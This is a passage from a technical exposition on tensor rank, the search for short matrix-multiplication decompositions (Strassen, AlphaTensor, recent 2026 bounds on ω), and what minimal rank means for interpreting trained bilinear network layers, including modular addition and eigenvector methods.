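Many tensors meet none of the conditions above, and people search for short decompositions of them without any guarantee. The most intense searches have been for decompositions of the tensors that describe matrix multiplication, because a shorter decomposition can mean a faster algorithm. The tensor for multiplying two n × n matrices A and B has size n² × n² × n², with one index for the entries of A, one for those of B and one for those of the product C. It has n³ ones and is zero elsewhere. For 2 × 2 matrices, it is 4 × 4 × 4 and its eight ones correspond to the eight multiplications in the schoolbook method.

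### How r terms become r multiplications

Each term is again one multiplication, here of a linear function of A's entries by a linear function of B's. Strassen's decomposition has seven, with these weights in the entries of C:

| Product | c₁₁ | c₁₂ | c₂₁ | c₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
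| m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, c₁₂ is m₃ + m₅. The two copies of a₁₁b₂₂ cancel, which leaves a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

In every product in Strassen's method, the entries of A stand to the left of those of B, so the method still works when the entries are themselves matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks. Multiplying two of them then takes seven block products with seven multiplications each, or 49 instead of 64. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, applying the method recursively through ten levels takes 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. Mårtensson, Stankovski Wagner and Stapleton (2026), in *A Rank 23 Algorithm for Multiplying 3 x 3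 Matrices*, count 18 additions in Strassen's method against four in the schoolbook method, but adding large blocks takes far less computation than multiplying them.

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains that a decomposition with r terms for multiplying n × n matrices gives a method for multiplying large N × N matrices in about N^(log r/log n) operations. With n = 2 and r = 7, the exponent is 2.807.

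### The records for small matrices

As of late 2026, the bounds stand as follows:

| Matrices | Numbers allowed in the terms | Schoolbook method | Fewest terms found | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | any field | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 × 3 | integers, or 0 and 1 modulo 2 | 27 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 × 3 | rational, real or complex | 27 | 23 | at least 19 |
| 4 × 4 | 0 and 1 modulo 2 | 64 | 47 | at least 34 |
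| 4 × 4 | rational, real or complex | 64 | 48 | at least 34 |

Julian Laderman found a 23-term decomposition for multiplying 3 × 3 matrices in 1976, and nobody has found one with 22. Beating Strassen's method on large matrices would take 21 terms, since 22 would give an exponent of log 22/log 3, or 2.814, slightly above Strassen's 2.807. With no progress on the number of multiplications, people have worked on reducing the additions. *51 Additions per Recursive Step for Rank-23 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026) continues a series of papers that began in 2025 with 60 additions.

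For 4 × 4 matrices, the 49 terms from using Strassen's method twice remained the record until 2022, when DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a decomposition with 47 terms that works modulo 2. AlphaTensor treats decomposition as a single-player game. The position is a tensor, each move subtracts a rank-one term, and the aim is to reach zero in as few moves as possible. A neural network, trained by reinforcement learning on its own games, proposes the moves. Modulo 2, the 4 × 4 problem offers (2¹⁶ − 1)³, or about 280 trillion, moves at each step, compared with the 18 that Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* (2022) gives for a Rubik's Cube.

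Neural networks are not essential for this kind of search. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer start from a known decomposition and look for two terms that share a vector, which they can rewrite as

u ⊗ v₁ ⊗ w₁ + u ⊗ v₂ ⊗ w₂ = u ⊗ (v₁ + v₂) ⊗ w₁ + u ⊗ v₂ ⊗ (w₂ − w₁).

An exchange keeps the number of terms the same, but after many random exchanges two terms may share two vectors, and then they merge into one. AlphaTensor had lowered the record for multiplying 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 multiplications to 96. Within days, Kauers and Moosbauer started from its solution and used exchanges to reach 95.

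A decomposition modulo 2 can't be used directly for ordinary numbers, because it may rely on 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, found the first 48-term decomposition that works for complex numbers. It searches for a program that finds decompositions. Language models rewrite the program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions are changed further. In this case, the program fits the terms by gradient descent and pushes their entries towards round values.

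Other researchers soon removed the complex numbers. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) converts complex algorithms into rational ones, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a 48-term version with smaller rounding errors. The version in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) needs 204 further operations and works in any number system that contains ½.

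A bilinear layer can do slightly better than all of these. Abraham Waksman showed in 1970 that 46 multiplications are enough for 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers. His products mix entries of A and B in the same factor, so they rely on ab = ba and fail when the entries are themselves matrix blocks. A bilinear layer multiplies numbers, so it can carry out Waksman's method with 46 hidden units.

### Finding a decomposition and ruling out a shorter one

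Checking a proposed decomposition only requires adding up its terms and comparing the sum with the target tensor, which has 729 entries for 3 × 3 matrix multiplication. Tomar (2026), in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, ran this check modulo 2 on a collection of 64,159 published 23-term schemes and found that 1,920 failed. Changing one factor of one product repaired each of them.

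Search has produced more than 60,000 decompositions with 23 terms for 3 × 3 matrices and none with 22, which suggests that 23 is the minimum but doesn't prove it. A 1971 proof showed that 2 × 2 matrices need seven terms. For 3 × 3 matrices, the best lower bound that holds in every field is 19, which Markus Bläser proved in 2003. His formula gives 34 for 4 × 4. Modulo 2, the bound for 3 × 3 matrices rose four times in 2026. *A Lower Bound of 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over F2* (2026) raised it from 20 to 21. Rudich and Rousseau then reached 22 in *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (2026), with a proof of about a million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. In October, Tomar raised the bound to 23, which settled the minimum modulo 2.

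Tomar's proof is an exhaustive search, made feasible by conditions on the first factors of the products. Suppose 22 products were enough to compute AB. If A is a multiple t of the identity matrix, then AB = tB, which still takes nine multiplications, one for each entry of B. So at least nine of the 22 products must have a first factor that is nonzero on the identity matrix. Other restrictions on A give many more such conditions. Modulo 2, there are 511 possible first factors and about 2 × 10³⁸ ways to choose 22 different ones. The conditions and the tensor's symmetries reduce these to 75,327,600 sets. A computer search found no second and third factors that would complete any of them.

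The result extends to integer coefficients, because any integer decomposition gives one modulo 2. A rational decomposition with 22 terms could still exist, but at least one of its coefficients would need an even denominator. This is plausible, since the rational 48-term algorithms above need ½.

Håstad's point that there may be no easily checked evidence that a decomposition has the fewest possible terms concerns large tensors in general. But even for a tensor as small as 9 × 9 × 9, the evidence is already enormous.

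### How the number of terms grows with the size of the matrices

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest number such that, for every ε > 0, the rank of the n × n problem grows no faster than n to the power ω + ε. Counting additions as well as multiplications, or using border rank instead of rank, would give the same exponent. Since the product has n² independent entries, ω is at least 2.

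*When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) lists the successive upper bounds on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication. Strassen's bound of 2.807 had fallen to 2.376 by 1990 and to 2.371339 by 2024. Google DeepMind's optimiser lowered it to 2.371177 in August 2026, and in October OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4.

The proof builds on a way to multiply polynomials using few multiplications. The product of a + bt and c + dt has the coefficients ac, ad + bc and bd, and Gauss's trick computes all of them with three multiplications. In general, multiplying two polynomials with p coefficients each takes 2p − 1 multiplications instead of p², because the product's values at 2p − 1 points determine its coefficients. OpenAI's new step was a way to extract separate matrix multiplications from a tensor in which they share one index.

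Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, show how much this step achieves even with a small tensor from the 1980s. Take the three outputs

x₀y₁ + x₁y₀, x₀y₂ + x₂y₀ and x₀y₃ + x₃y₀.

The four products x₀y₀ and (x₀ + εxᵢ)(y₀ + εyᵢ), for i = 1, 2, 3, approximate the three sums x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀ as closely as we like. The tensor consists of two small matrix multiplications of size three that share an index, so the new step yields 4 ≥ (3 + 3)^(ω/3), which means ω is at most 2.3212. This is already lower than any bound published before September 2026. The short approximate decomposition had been available for decades, but people lacked a way to use it.

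None of this helps with small matrices. *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (Vrana and Zuiddam, 2026) reports that, for each p, the proof bounds the exponent by (9/4) × log(2p − 1)/log p. The construction behind this bound uses p⁸ × p⁸ matrices. The bound first drops below Strassen's 2.807 at p = 15, when the matrices have about 2.6 billion rows and as many columns, and the construction then has to be repeated many times. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) turns the proof into an explicit algorithm for any exponent above 9/4.

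In November, OpenAI proved that ω is also at least 9/4, so it is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had doubted this, but had not expected a proof of any bound above 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP. Maier (2026) outlines the argument, which is by contradiction, in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A faster algorithm would allow certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different to be compressed repeatedly, until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows. Go Check Yourself (2026) rebuilt the 257,771-line Lean proof of the exponent in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, and the proof passed two independent checkers.

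OpenAI's paper also gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 on the number of multiplications or divisions needed to multiply two n × n matrices, for every n ≥ 2. A decomposition with fewer terms would violate this bound, so it applies to the rank too. The bound is weak for small matrices. At n = 3 it is 5.9, so it requires at least six terms, while Bläser's bound is 19. It is below the obvious minimum of n² until n = 16, and below Bläser's bound for large matrices, roughly 2.5n², until n is about 625.

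No amount of search on small matrices could find the true exponent of matrix multiplication. A decomposition for 4 × 4 matrices has at least 34 terms, so the best exponent it could give is log 34/log 4, about 2.54.

### Strassen's asymptotic rank conjecture

The exponent is a special case of asymptotic rank, which is defined for every tensor. The Kronecker product of two tensors has one entry for each pair of their entries, equal to the product of the pair. The Kronecker product of the 2 × 2 matrix multiplication tensor with itself is the 4 × 4 one, with each 4 × 4 matrix treated as a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks. If a tensor has a decomposition with r terms, its N-th Kronecker power has one with at most rᴺ terms, but there may be a shorter decomposition that is not built from decompositions of the original tensor. The asymptotic rank is the limit, as N grows, of the N-th root of the rank of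 the N-th Kronecker power.

The tensor for 2 × 2 matrix multiplication has rank 7. Its Kronecker square, the tensor for 4 × 4 matrix multiplication, has rank at most 48 over the rationals, and the square root of 48 is about 6.93. As k grows, the kth root of the rank of the kth Kronecker power approaches 2^ω, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. The exact value of ω is unknown, but it is below 2.3714, so the limit is below 5.18.

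In its general form, Strassen's conjecture states that the asymptotic rank of every complex tensor with three indices equals its simplest lower bound, the largest of the multilinear ranks R₁, R₂ and R₃. This holds for the layer with outputs bd and ad + bc, which has rank three but asymptotic rank two, because its border rank and multilinear ranks are all two. For 2 × 2 matrix multiplication the multilinear ranks are all four, so the conjecture would make ω equal to 2. The lower bound of 4.76 from November 2026 refutes the conjecture because it is larger than 4.

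This shows that some tensors need more terms than the minimum their dimensions permit, however many copies we nest. The result does not change the rank of any particular tensor, and a network layer contains only one copy of its interaction tensor.

### What carries over to other tensors

A search that has stalled for decades is weak evidence that it has reached the minimum. The record for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices stood at 49 terms for more than fifty years before it was broken. The record for 3 × 3 matrices has also stood for fifty years, and it turned out to be the minimum for integer coefficients. The lack of progress looked the same in both cases. For other tensors too, the number of terms at which a search stops is only an upper bound on the rank.

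It's harder to say whether search would do as well on other tensors. The largest tensor in the table of records has 4,096 entries, while the tensor for a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has about 134 million. The entries of the table's tensors are exactly 0 or 1, so people can restrict the search to a few simple coefficients and check the answer exactly, which they can't do with trained weights. Matrix multiplication also has many symmetries, because changing the bases of the matrices turns one decomposition into another. Tomar's proof used a group of 56,448 symmetries to shrink the search, and a typical tensor has no comparable group.

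Matrix multiplication tensors are also unusually compressible. By the formula for generic rank given earlier, almost every complex 16 × 16 × 16 tensor has rank 90, but the 4 × 4 matrix multiplication tensor, which is the same size, needs at most 48 terms. The gap is much wider for 100 × 100 matrices, whose tensor is 10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000. The generic rank at that size is about 33 million, while Strassen's method needs at most 7⁷, or 823,543, terms. Finding a short decomposition for matrix multiplication is therefore no reason to expect one for a tensor without such structure.

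In other respects, matrix multiplication tensors may be harder to decompose than tensors that arise elsewhere. The 3 × 3 multiplication tensor has thousands of known 23-term decompositions, so there is no single answer for a method to converge on. Algebraic methods for generic terms also don't apply, because they require the number of terms to be less than twice the tensor's dimension, and 23 is more than 2.5 times this tensor's dimension of nine. By contrast, Jennrich's algorithm can decompose a 512 × 512 × 512 tensor built from 300 generic terms with little more than one eigenvector computation, although that tensor has about 30,000 times as many entries as the 4 × 4 multiplication tensor.

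## Does the hardness apply to the weights of a trained bilinear layer?

Searches for fast matrix multiplication start with a tensor and look for terms. A trained bilinear layer already provides terms, one for each hidden unit, and the question is whether fewer would do. In the worst case, answering it is as hard as finding the fewest terms from the tensor alone. For typical weights, though, there is probably no exact explanation with fewer terms than the layer has hidden units.

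### From a tensor to a layer

Suppose a layer has two separate inputs a and b, and each hidden unit multiplies a linear function of a by a linear function of b. Such a layer can represent any tensor T. For each nonzero entry Tᵢⱼₖ, one hidden unit computes aⱼbₖ and adds it to output i with weight Tᵢⱼₖ. Another layer computes the same function exactly when its units add up to the same tensor, so the width of the narrowest equivalent layer is the tensor rank. A fast method that always found the narrowest layer would therefore compute the rank of every tensor. Bhargava and colleagues draw the same conclusion for arithmetic circuits, where finding the circuit with the fewest products is equivalent to computing tensor rank.

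Knowing the weights doesn't help in the worst case. They already contain one decomposition, but a decomposition of moderate length is easy to write down for the hard tensors too. Håstad's tensor for the two-clause formula becomes a layer with two inputs of nine numbers each, 11 outputs and 21 hidden units, one for each nonzero row of a slice. Building this layer doesn't require knowing whether the formula is satisfiable. For n variables and m clauses, it has 5n + 3m units, and it can shrink to 4n + 2m exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

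Even when all of a layer's weights are known and it has at most one unit too many, it is NP-hard to decide whether it has that extra unit. The proof takes any 3-SAT formula and adds a new variable z as a fourth alternative in every clause. (A clause with four literals splits into two clauses with three, using a helper variable.) It then adds the four clauses "not z, or p, or q", with p and q each negated or not, which together force z to be false. Setting z to true satisfies every clause except exactly one of these four. By Håstad's construction, this assignment gives a layer with one unit more than the threshold. The layer can be rewritten with one unit fewer exactly when the original formula is satisfiable.

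The hardness result concerns layers whose weights someone has chosen to encode a formula. It also assumes separate inputs and many outputs, and the problem changes if either assumption fails.

### One output direction is a matrix problem

For a single output direction, the layer computes xᵀQx, where Q is the interaction matrix. Arefin and colleagues give the exact number of hidden units that this takes. Let n₊ and n₋ be the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues of Q. Then the smallest width is

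- n₊ + n₋ for tied units, which square one linear function, and
- max(n₊, n₋) for untied units, which multiply two.

The proof starts by using the eigenvectors of Q to write xᵀQx as a sum of n₊ squares minus a sum of n₋ squares, which is a layer of n₊ + n₋ tied units. A layer with fewer tied units cannot compute xᵀQx, because each unit contributes a rank-one matrix and Q has rank n₊ + n₋.

Untied units can do better because a difference of two squares is a single product:

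s² − t² = (s + t)(s − t).

Pairing positive squares with negative ones uses up the smaller group. Each pair takes one unit, and so does each leftover square, so the total is max(n₊, n₋) units.

To see that fewer untied units never suffice, suppose that m of them compute xᵀQx. Each product is itself a difference of two squares,

(u·x)(v·x) = ¼((u + v)·x)² − ¼((u − v)·x)²,

so the whole layer is a sum of m squares minus another m squares. If n₊ were larger than m, we could look among the combinations of the n₊ eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. Making all m of the added squares zero imposes only m linear conditions, so some nonzero x in this space meets them. At that x, the layer's output is zero or negative, but xᵀQx is positive, which is a contradiction. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that m is at least n₋.

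For example, the function x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − x₄² needs four tied units or three untied ones. Untying the units doesn't reduce the number needed for a plain sum of squares. The largest reduction, a factor of two, comes when there are equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues.

Arefin and colleagues tested the theorem by training layers on targets with eight inputs and six combinations of n₊ and n₋. They used 256 random inputs and kept the best of eight restarts for each of three seeds. For both tied and untied units, the loss stayed large with one unit fewer than predicted and fell to machine precision at the predicted width. A quadratic function with one output can be approximated arbitrarily closely only at widths that also compute it exactly, so border rank equals rank here. When they fitted tied units to x₁² + x₂² − x₃² − x₄², the relative squared errors with one, two and three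 units were 75, 50 and 25 percent, as the theory predicts.

Spiizer (2026), in *Partial Homogenization and the Structure of Optimal Algebraic Algorithms*, proves that the untied count, max(n₊, n₋), is also the minimum for circuits of any depth, even if each product may have any number of factors.

A computer can compute and count the eigenvalues of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in well under an hour. The fewest-units problem is therefore easy for one output direction, and NP-hardness does not apply to it. But the units are usually not unique, just as a matrix usually has many shortest decompositions.

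### Many outputs that share one input

Most layers have many outputs, and both factors of each hidden unit read the same input x. For such a layer there are three natural counts: the smallest number of untied units, the tensor rank of the symmetrised interaction tensor, and the smallest number of tied units. Each count is at most the next, and the last is at most twice the first, because an untied unit can be written as a difference of two squares, each of which is a tied unit. The product x₁x₂ reaches this bound, since it takes one untied unit but two tied units. Its symmetrised tensor also has rank two.

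Sharing an input can also save units compared with keeping a and b apart. *Bounds for Bilinear Complexity of Noncommutative Group Algebras* (2010) calls the two counts the rank and the multiplicative complexity. The second is never the larger, and it is at least half the first. A unit that mixes the inputs,

(l·a + l′·b)(r·a + r′·b),

contributes two products that pair a with b, namely (l·a)(r′·b) and (r·a)(l′·b). Two separated units can therefore replace it. What remains depends on a alone or b alone and has to cancel in the total.

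Shmuel Winograd's 1968 method for multiplying matrices exploits this. The product (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) equals x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, which is two of the four terms in an inner product, plus the unwanted terms x₁x₂ and y₁y₂. Since x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, the method computes each once and reuses it for many entries. According to *Fast Matrix Multiplication and Symbolic Computation* (2016), this takes ½n³ + n² multiplications for n × n matrices instead of n³. For 4 × 4 matrices that is 48, two more than Waksman's later method needs.

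Because the counts can differ by a factor of two, a hardness theorem for one of them doesn't automatically cover the others. Håstad's gap, after all, is a single term. The situation is as follows:

| Layer | Smallest width | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate inputs, many outputs | tensor rank | NP-hard over the reals (Hillar and Lim) |
| Shared input, one output | n₊ + n₋ tied units or max(n₊, n₋) untied | easy |
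| Shared input, many outputs, tied units | between tensor rank and symmetric rank | NP-hard, from the proof by Shitov |
| Shared input, many outputs, untied units | between half the tensor rank and the tensor rank | NP-hard by the argument below, apparently unpublished |

Shitov's proof that symmetric rank is NP-hard also implies that finding the smallest number of tied units is NP-hard. The proof embeds an arbitrary n × n × n tensor T in a larger symmetric one. Shitov shows that the larger tensor's ordinary rank is at least the rank of T plus 4.5(n² + n), and that its symmetric rank is at most the same number. The smallest number of tied units lies between these two ranks, because a symmetric term has three equal vectors and is therefore a tied unit w ⊗ u ⊗ u, and every tied unit is an ordinary term. All three counts are therefore equal for these tensors, so a method that found the smallest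 number of tied units would give the rank of T after subtracting 4.5(n² + n).

No published theorem seems to cover the question for untied units, but one can be derived from known results. The derivation uses the earlier problem of filling in a matrix's missing entries to minimize its rank. Shitov proved that even deciding whether rank three is possible is as hard as solving polynomial equations.

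The earlier matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, ?) can be turned into a layer with inputs a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂. One output contains the known entries, a₁b₁ + 2a₁b₂ + 3a₂b₁, and another is the product at the blank, a₂b₂. Two hidden units, a₂b₂ and (a₁ + 3a₂)(b₁ + 2b₂), are enough to compute both outputs. Filling the blank with 6 lets the whole matrix factor into the single product (a₁ + 3a₂)(b₁ + 2b₂), and the layer recovers the known entries by subtracting 6a₂b₂.

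In general, let the matrix have τ blanks, and give each blank its own output. Suppose that m untied units compute all the outputs. The τ blank products are linearly independent combinations of the units, so we can replace τ of the units with them without changing the span. The output for the known entries is then a combination of the blank products and the m − τ remaining units. Subtracting the blank products' terms from this output leaves aᵀBb, where B is the matrix with its blanks filled in some way, so the m − τ remaining units compute aᵀBb. As a quadratic form in the shared input (a, b), aᵀBb has rank(B) positive and rank(B) negative eigenvalues, so by the theorem for one output it needs at least rank(B) units. The smallest width is therefore τ plus the lowest rank over all ways of filling the blanks, and finding this width is NP-hard.

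Computing a quadratic function with several layers takes at least as many products in total as computing it with a single bilinear layer. Strassen proved this for circuits that nest two-factor products and add constants, in a theorem that Spiizer uses.

### The hidden units are usually the shortest decomposition

Language models with about seven billion parameters often have layers with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and 11,008 hidden units. Most of these layers use gates such as SwiGLU rather than plain products, but a bilinear layer of the same size would have about 2.7 times as many terms as input dimensions.

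That is too many for any known efficient method with a guarantee for generic terms, since those methods only handle fewer than twice the dimension, or 8,192 terms. But it is far below the n^1.5, or about 262,000, that methods for random terms can handle. Someone with only the interaction tensor could therefore recover the hidden units if the weights were random, at least in principle, but would have no guarantee for generic weights. Someone with the weights can read the hidden units directly.

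The owner wants a shorter list, but uniqueness is an obstacle. A list of generic terms is usually unique until its length nearly reaches the generic rank, which is about 5.6 million at this size. *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank* (2011) proves uniqueness for up to 2²² terms, or about 4.2 million, so 11,008 generic terms have no shorter replacement. *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors* (Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven, 2014) confirms uniqueness up to one below the generic rank for all sizes with fewer than 15,000 entries, apart from a few known exceptions.

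Those theorems treat the two inputs as separate. For a shared input, a simple count shows that 11,008 untied units are generically the minimum, though not that they are unique:

1. Consider all functions that m − 1 units can compute or approximate arbitrarily closely. If allowing one more unit added nothing to this set, allowing two or three more would add nothing either, and m − 1 units could approximate every quadratic function of this size.
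2. For m = 11,008 they can't. Quadratic functions with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs have about 34 billion coefficients, and 11,007 units supply only about 135 million adjustable numbers.
3. So some layers with 11,008 units lie outside the reach of 11,007. The weights for which this fails satisfy polynomial equations that are not always true, and such weights have measure zero.

So for almost all weights, removing even one unit leaves an error above some positive bound, however the remaining weights are chosen.

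The number of units needed depends heavily on the number of output directions. For one direction, 4,096 units are always enough, and about 2,048 are enough when there are roughly as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. The layer has 11,008 units, at least 6,912 more than it needs for that direction. For eleven generic output directions, the same count shows that all 11,008 are needed. A researcher can therefore get a short, exact account of a layer's output in any one direction, but these accounts don't combine into a short account of the whole layer.

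Trained weights may not be generic. Random initialization and the noise of random batches make exact coincidences unlikely, but training can also produce structure. A penalty on large weights may shrink a unit to nothing, or two units may end up sharing two of their three vectors, so that one unit could replace both. It is also harder to prove that a particular layer has no superfluous unit than to prove it for almost all layers. Most practical lower bounds on rank come from flattenings, and these bounds stop near twice the dimension, well short of 11,008.

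The minimum number of terms in an exact decomposition of a trained layer is most likely the width the layer already has. NP-hardness would then not matter, because even an algorithm that computed tensor rank instantly would return that width, 11,008, and give the researcher no shorter explanation. The hard cases are layers with some hidden algebraic coincidence, like the ones that encode formulas, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce them.

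### What a shorter account costs in error

A layer with 10,000 units could still be a good approximation even if the exact minimum is 11,008. In one of Arefin and colleagues' tests, random cubic polynomials in five variables needed five untied units, as the generic count predicts. With four units, the smallest relative squared errors were at least 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which rules out an exact fit but might be acceptable for an explanation.

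For bilinear layers with random weights, using far fewer terms would probably make the approximation much less accurate. Random terms of this size are nearly perpendicular to each other, so if all units are equally strong, deleting a tenth of them removes about a tenth of the tensor's squared size. Adjusting the remaining units might recover some of this, but they overlap little with the deleted ones.

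Trained weights could be easier to decompose than the worst case. Arefin and colleagues trained a small gated layer with eight inputs, eight outputs and eight hidden units to imitate a random network, and then fitted new layers to its outputs. With four hidden units, the median relative error was 40 percent. With eight it was still 10 percent, even though the original weights fit exactly, so part of the error at four units may also come from poor optimization. With ten it was about 0.01 percent. This is only one tiny layer, but the results give no sign that far fewer units would be enough. They also show that a search can leave a large error even when a short exact answer exists.

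Those errors are averages over Gaussian inputs, while a layer inside a language model receives a much narrower range of inputs. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) tested how much this matters for the ordinary, non-bilinear layers of three small language models. The replacement layers contained thousands of small groups of units but used only a few groups on each input. On real activations, they matched the original layer better than a standard layer with the same number of active units did. This advantage disappeared on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. The replacements are short only in the number of units they use on each input, since they contain many units in total. Still, the result shows that a layer can have a simpler description on the inputs it actually receives than its weights alone would suggest.

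### Addition modulo 113

Modular addition is a good test case because both the exact rank and the trained solutions are known. The task is to add two numbers a and b between 0 and 112 and keep the remainder after division by 113. The inputs are two lists of 113 numbers, one with a 1 at position a, the other with a 1 at position b, and zeros elsewhere. Each possible answer has its own output, with an exact target of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The interaction tensor has 113 × 113 = 12,769 ones, and the obvious layer uses one hidden unit for each.

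The Fourier transform reduces this to 113 products over the complex numbers. It rewrites each input list as a combination of 113 waves, and adding a and b then means multiplying the two coefficients of each wave. The tensor has 113 linearly independent slices, so no method can use fewer products.

Network weights are real. The constant wave has real coefficients and takes one product. The other 112 form 56 conjugate pairs, one for each frequency, and each pair takes one complex multiplication, or three real products. The total is

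1 + 3 × 56 = 169.

A 1981 theorem by Alfred Alder and Strassen shows that 169 products is the minimum, even when a hidden unit may mix the two inputs. Spiizer proves the stronger result that every way of using exactly 169 products splits by frequency, with one product for the constant wave and three for each of the others. Any exact explanation with the fewest products therefore reveals the waves. There is still some freedom in choosing the three products within each frequency, as there is in complex multiplication.

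A network trained to pick the right answer doesn't need to reproduce this tensor. It only needs the right output to be the largest, and a single frequency can achieve that. Let θ = 2π/113 and give output c the score

cos(θ(a + b − c)) = cos(θc) cos(θ(a + b)) + sin(θc) sin(θ(a + b)).

The factors cos(θ(a + b)) and sin(θ(a + b)) are the real and imaginary parts of a product of two complex numbers, one depending on a and the other on b. Three hidden units compute both parts. For a = 50 and b = 80, the right answer, 17, has a score of 1, while 16 and 18 each have a score of 0.9985. The right output has the highest score for all 12,769 pairs, but the margin is so small that slight noise would change the answer.

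Adding a second frequency, 15 times the first, takes three more products. The right answer then scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.83, which widens the gap between them from 0.0015 to 0.17.

| Requirement | Real products |
|---|---|
| Exact outputs, one product for each pair | 12,769 |
| Exact outputs, fewest possible | 169 |
| Right output largest, two frequencies | 6 |
| Right output largest, one frequency | 3 |

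The 12,769 input pairs determine every entry of the exact tensor, so considering only real inputs does not reduce the number of terms needed here. The entire reduction comes from relaxing the requirements on the outputs.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) analyses how the gap grows when a network uses randomly chosen frequencies to add numbers modulo n. To keep the best wrong answer's score below a fixed fraction of the right answer's, the number of frequencies only needs to grow in proportion to log n, whereas the exact real rank grows in proportion to n.

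Trained networks do use this freedom. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear layer with 64 hidden units on 60 percent of the pairs, and it answered all the held-out pairs correctly. Its interaction tensor has only 64 terms, so it cannot equal the exact one, which has rank 169. An interpretability researcher who computed the rank of modular addition would therefore have the shortest explanation of the exact tensor, not of the one the network learned.

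The number of frequencies a network uses depends on its width and its training objective. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Depen Morwani and colleagues about networks of tied units that maximize the gap between right and wrong answers for a given weight size. For p = 113, such a network uses all 56 frequencies if it has at least 448 units, though each unit has only one frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) observed the same pattern after ordinary gradient training, with the frequencies spread almost evenly over the units.

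This structure makes a shorter exact decomposition possible. However many hidden units share a frequency, they depend on only four quantities, the sine and cosine for a and for b, and they contribute to only two output directions. Each direction needs at most four units, by the theorem for one output. A layer with 2,000 units and 56 frequencies could therefore shrink to at most 448 units without any error, and to 168 if each frequency computes exactly a complex multiplication. Trained weights only approximate perfect waves, though. The small deviations are enough to raise the exact minimum, possibly to the full width, so a researcher has to ignore them to find the short description.

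## What do interpretability methods for bilinear networks compute instead of the minimal rank?

Finding the waves in a modular addition layer requires some idea of what to look for, and nobody has one for most trained layers. Researchers who study bilinear networks fix part of the problem in advance, usually a direction in the output, instead of searching for the fewest terms. The rest is then a matrix problem with a fast, exact solution. The resulting lists of terms are often easy to interpret but longer than necessary.

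### One output direction at a time

Pearce and colleagues start from an output direction that already means something, such as the one that raises a classifier's score for the digit 5. Fixing this direction turns the interaction tensor into an interaction matrix Q. Because Q is symmetric, it has real eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ of length one, and the output in the chosen direction is

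xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each term squares one linear function of the input, so it is a tied unit. Because there are no cross terms, a researcher can study each eigenvector separately and add up the contributions.

The sum has n₊ + n₋ terms, the minimum for tied units. Keeping only the k terms whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value also gives the best rank-k approximation. Unlike a search for tensor terms, the computation cannot get stuck in a poor solution.

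The restriction to squares can still double the number of terms compared with untied units. The eigenvectors must also be perpendicular, even if the patterns a layer responds to are not. Pearce and colleagues expect this to make the eigenvectors harder to interpret when many eigenvalues are large.

Decomposing each output separately can require many more terms. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier workshop paper on the same method, used a digit classifier whose bilinear layer has 300 inputs and 300 hidden units. Each of the ten digits has up to 300 eigenvectors, so expressing all ten scores exactly can take 3,000 terms, compared with the 300 that the layer's weights already provide, one per hidden unit.

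### Eight squares for three products

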